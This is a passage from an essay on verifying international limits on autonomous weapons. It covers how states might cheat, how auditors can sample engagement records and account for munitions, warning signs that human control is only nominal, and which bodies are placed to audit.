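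A state could also stage a record by filming an operator who presses a button whenever the software tells her to. The record would show her order coming before the shot, and the codes would match. The state could also attack with weapons that have no glass box. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a cheater who wants to avoid detection will exploit the weakest check, so that check limits the chance of catching them. Suppose inspectors would detect staged records 95% of the time but unregistered weapons only 10% of the time. A careful cheater would use unregistered weapons and face a 10% risk of being caught. Raising the detection rate for staged records to 99% would not change that risk, so the inspectors would do better to spend the money on counting weapons.

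Sudden withdrawal is harder to deal with. A state could comply for years and then install target-selection software on its whole fleet on the first day of a war. Mittelsteadt judges verification by a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who wanted to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively. Records that arrive a year later don't meet that standard. Altmann includes the option of having the treaty organisation collect the codes frequently over a secure channel. This could work better, because the organisation would notice within days if a state at war stopped sending them.

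Gubrud and Altmann reply that a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing in autonomous mode, which is difficult to hide on a large scale. Their follow-up, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that routine site inspections and national intelligence should reveal any programme big enough to be a strategic threat. This argument was stronger in 2013 than it is now, because an army that uses terminal guidance every day has much less left to test in secret. It is already testing recognition, tracking and the final approach in combat, and it can test target selection indoors on recorded video.

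An agreement can be useful even if verification is imperfect. Gubrud and Altmann note that the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers have no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. But autonomy offers an army far more than those weapons did, so relying on good faith to the same extent would be unwise.

### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether people made the decisions in an army's drone attacks last year. She can't watch every recording, so she picks some at random. She does this after the army has committed to all of the recordings, so it can't alter the ones she chooses.

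If a fraction p of the attacks lacked a human decision, the chance that n randomly chosen records include none of them is about (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 2% and n = 149, this is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or 4.9%, so an auditor who checks 149 records has a 95% chance of finding at least one such attack. For the same chance, she needs 299 records if the fraction is 1% and nearly 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

These numbers are correct only if the records are complete and she recognises every missing decision. If she notices only half of them, a true rate of 2% looks like 1%, and she needs 299 records instead of 149.

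The auditor should investigate attacks that look suspicious as well as a random sample. Altmann's scheme allows both. Suspicious cases are more likely to reveal violations, but only the random sample can be used to estimate how common violations are.

Suppose an army used 1,000 munitions, one per attack, but has records of only 940 attacks. An auditor checks 149 of those records and finds a human decision in every one. She can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of the recorded attacks (at most 18) lacked a human decision. But she knows nothing about the 60 unrecorded attacks, any or all of which could have been autonomous.

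| What the auditor does | Possible attacks without a human decision |
|---|---|
| Checks 149 records and finds no problem | Up to 18 recorded and 60 unrecorded, 78 in total |
| Checks all 940 records and finds no problem | Up to 60, all unrecorded |
| Checks 149 records and also accounts for the missing 60 | Up to 18, all recorded |

Reading another 791 records lowers the maximum from 78 to 60, whereas accounting for 60 munitions lowers it to 18 and is probably less work. The easiest way for a unit to cheat is also to leave its autonomous attacks out of the records, and a larger sample can't correct for that.

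The gaps may have innocent explanations. Some drones will have crashed on the way, and a shell may have destroyed a console along with its recordings. The auditor should trace each munition by serial number from delivery to use and see whether the gaps form a pattern. Sixty gaps spread across the army suggest poor record-keeping. If 50 of them come from one unit in a heavily jammed area, where an army has most to gain from autonomy, she should interview that unit.

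The codes can also help her here. If the treaty organisation holds a code for an attack but the army can't produce the record, the army had a record and has lost or withheld it. If the organisation has no code either, the attack may never have gone through a registered console.

The auditor also needs a source for the total of 1,000 munitions other than the unit that keeps the records. Otherwise, a dishonest unit with only 940 records could report 940 munitions, and the auditor would find no discrepancy.

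### Signs that control is only nominal

An operator may approve whatever the software proposes and still leave a complete set of records. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a proposal for documenting the work of AI software, stresses that the EU AI Act treats keeping logs and ensuring human oversight as separate duties. Longo similarly warns that traceability rules may "merely demonstrate control on paper". Four measurements can help an auditor tell whether the operator is making the decisions or just approving the software's.

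**Approval times.** Two seconds gives an operator time to read a target's label but not to check the street for people. However, she may have watched the target for ten minutes before the software prompted her for approval, so the auditor should measure the time from when the target first appeared on her screen. A long delay is only weak evidence that she checked, since she may have been doing something else.

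**Rejection rates.** Suppose an inspector at the tank company reviews 500 suspected cracks and confirms them all. If 2% of the software's suggestions were wrong, she should have rejected about ten. The chance of 500 correct suggestions in a row would be 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 24,000. So either she isn't checking properly or the software's error rate is much lower than 2%. The company can find out whether she is checking by adding some photographs of sound metal with false crack marks to her queue. An army can't plant false targets in a real attack, but it can do so in exercises, although operators may be more careful when they suspect a test. Managers shouldn't set a target for rejections, because operators could meet it by rejecting suggestions at random.

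The auditor should replay what was on the operator's screen and ask whether a competent person could have spotted a mistake from it. Nobody could have done so if the screen showed only "military truck, 94%". A competent operator could have spotted a mistake from live video, but the recording doesn't show whether she looked at it.

**Systems per operator.** Suppose one person supervises 20 drones that each propose an attack every ten minutes, and a proper check takes 30 seconds. The checks alone would take up all ten minutes, even if no two proposals arrived together. Twenty drones would be manageable if most were only watching roads. Altmann suggests also looking for signs of operator overload from the outside, since a swarm that splits into many independent groups may need more operators than an army could plausibly supply.

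Each of these signs has an innocent explanation, but they are hard to explain innocently when they all appear together. If an operator with 20 drones and no video approves every target in two seconds, she isn't making the decisions in any useful sense. The auditor should also find out who gave her that workload. Longo describes how blame tends to fall on the operator closest to the system, and reporting only her approval times would make this more likely.

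How much human control is enough depends on the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue against applying one standard to everything from systems that intercept rockets to weapons that search for targets in populated areas. They consider it deeply problematic to activate a weapon among civilians and then leave it unrestrained, but some defensive weapons may need only light control.

Hepworth and colleagues object to the idea of control, which they think assumes unsophisticated machines and encourages micromanagement. They prefer "meaningful human command", modeled on how a commander gives subordinates a purpose and limits, then trusts them to act. On this view, an auditor would compare what the drones did with the commander's orders and would not treat 20 drones per operator as a warning sign. Jamming can't interrupt written orders, but the orders can't show that a person chose a particular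 truck as a target, so they can't replace engagement records where the rules require that choice. The army should have to state its standard before the audit so that it can't pick whichever one it would pass.

### Who should carry out the audit

| Auditor | Access | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Source code, test results and delivery figures, but often not combat records | Wants to sell more and avoid liability |
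| Defence ministry | Potentially everything | Wants working weapons and no scandal |
| Exporting state | Whatever the buyer agreed to in the sale | Wants to prevent misuse, but also to keep a customer and an ally |
| International body | Whatever the treaty allows | Has no stake in the weapon, but depends on states for money and cooperation |

Although the manufacturer is well placed to tell whether an army has altered its software, it is a poor judge of whether its own product leads operators to approve the system's decisions without scrutiny. Eide and Holt point out that aircraft manufacturers don't certify their own aircraft.

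A ministry that audits its own systems can see more than any other auditor, and it has legal reasons to look. SIPRI's (2022) study of human responsibility for autonomous weapons discusses states' existing obligations to repress grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions and suppress other violations. Those obligations apply with or without a treaty on autonomy. But the ministry can also keep the results secret, and outsiders will have little reason to believe a favourable report.

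An exporting state can make access to engagement records a condition of the sale. It would learn far more about conversion to autonomous operation from these records than from end-use checks that count drones. It can enforce this condition by withholding spare parts. But many buyers would refuse to show a foreign government how they fight, and a seller with competitors may not insist.

For a treaty, Altmann favours an international organisation like the one that inspects chemical weapons, rather than having states inspect each other. No such organisation exists for autonomous weapons. In the meantime, he suggests that states voluntarily give their codes to a trusted intermediary, which could later confirm that a recording is authentic.

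A government could start doing this now. If it doesn't trust anyone abroad, it could give the codes to its own parliament's audit office. The codes would reveal nothing about operations, but the office could use them years later to check whether the ministry had changed its records. The office should also choose which records to check and get the number of munitions from the manufacturer, which has little reason to understate how many it sold.
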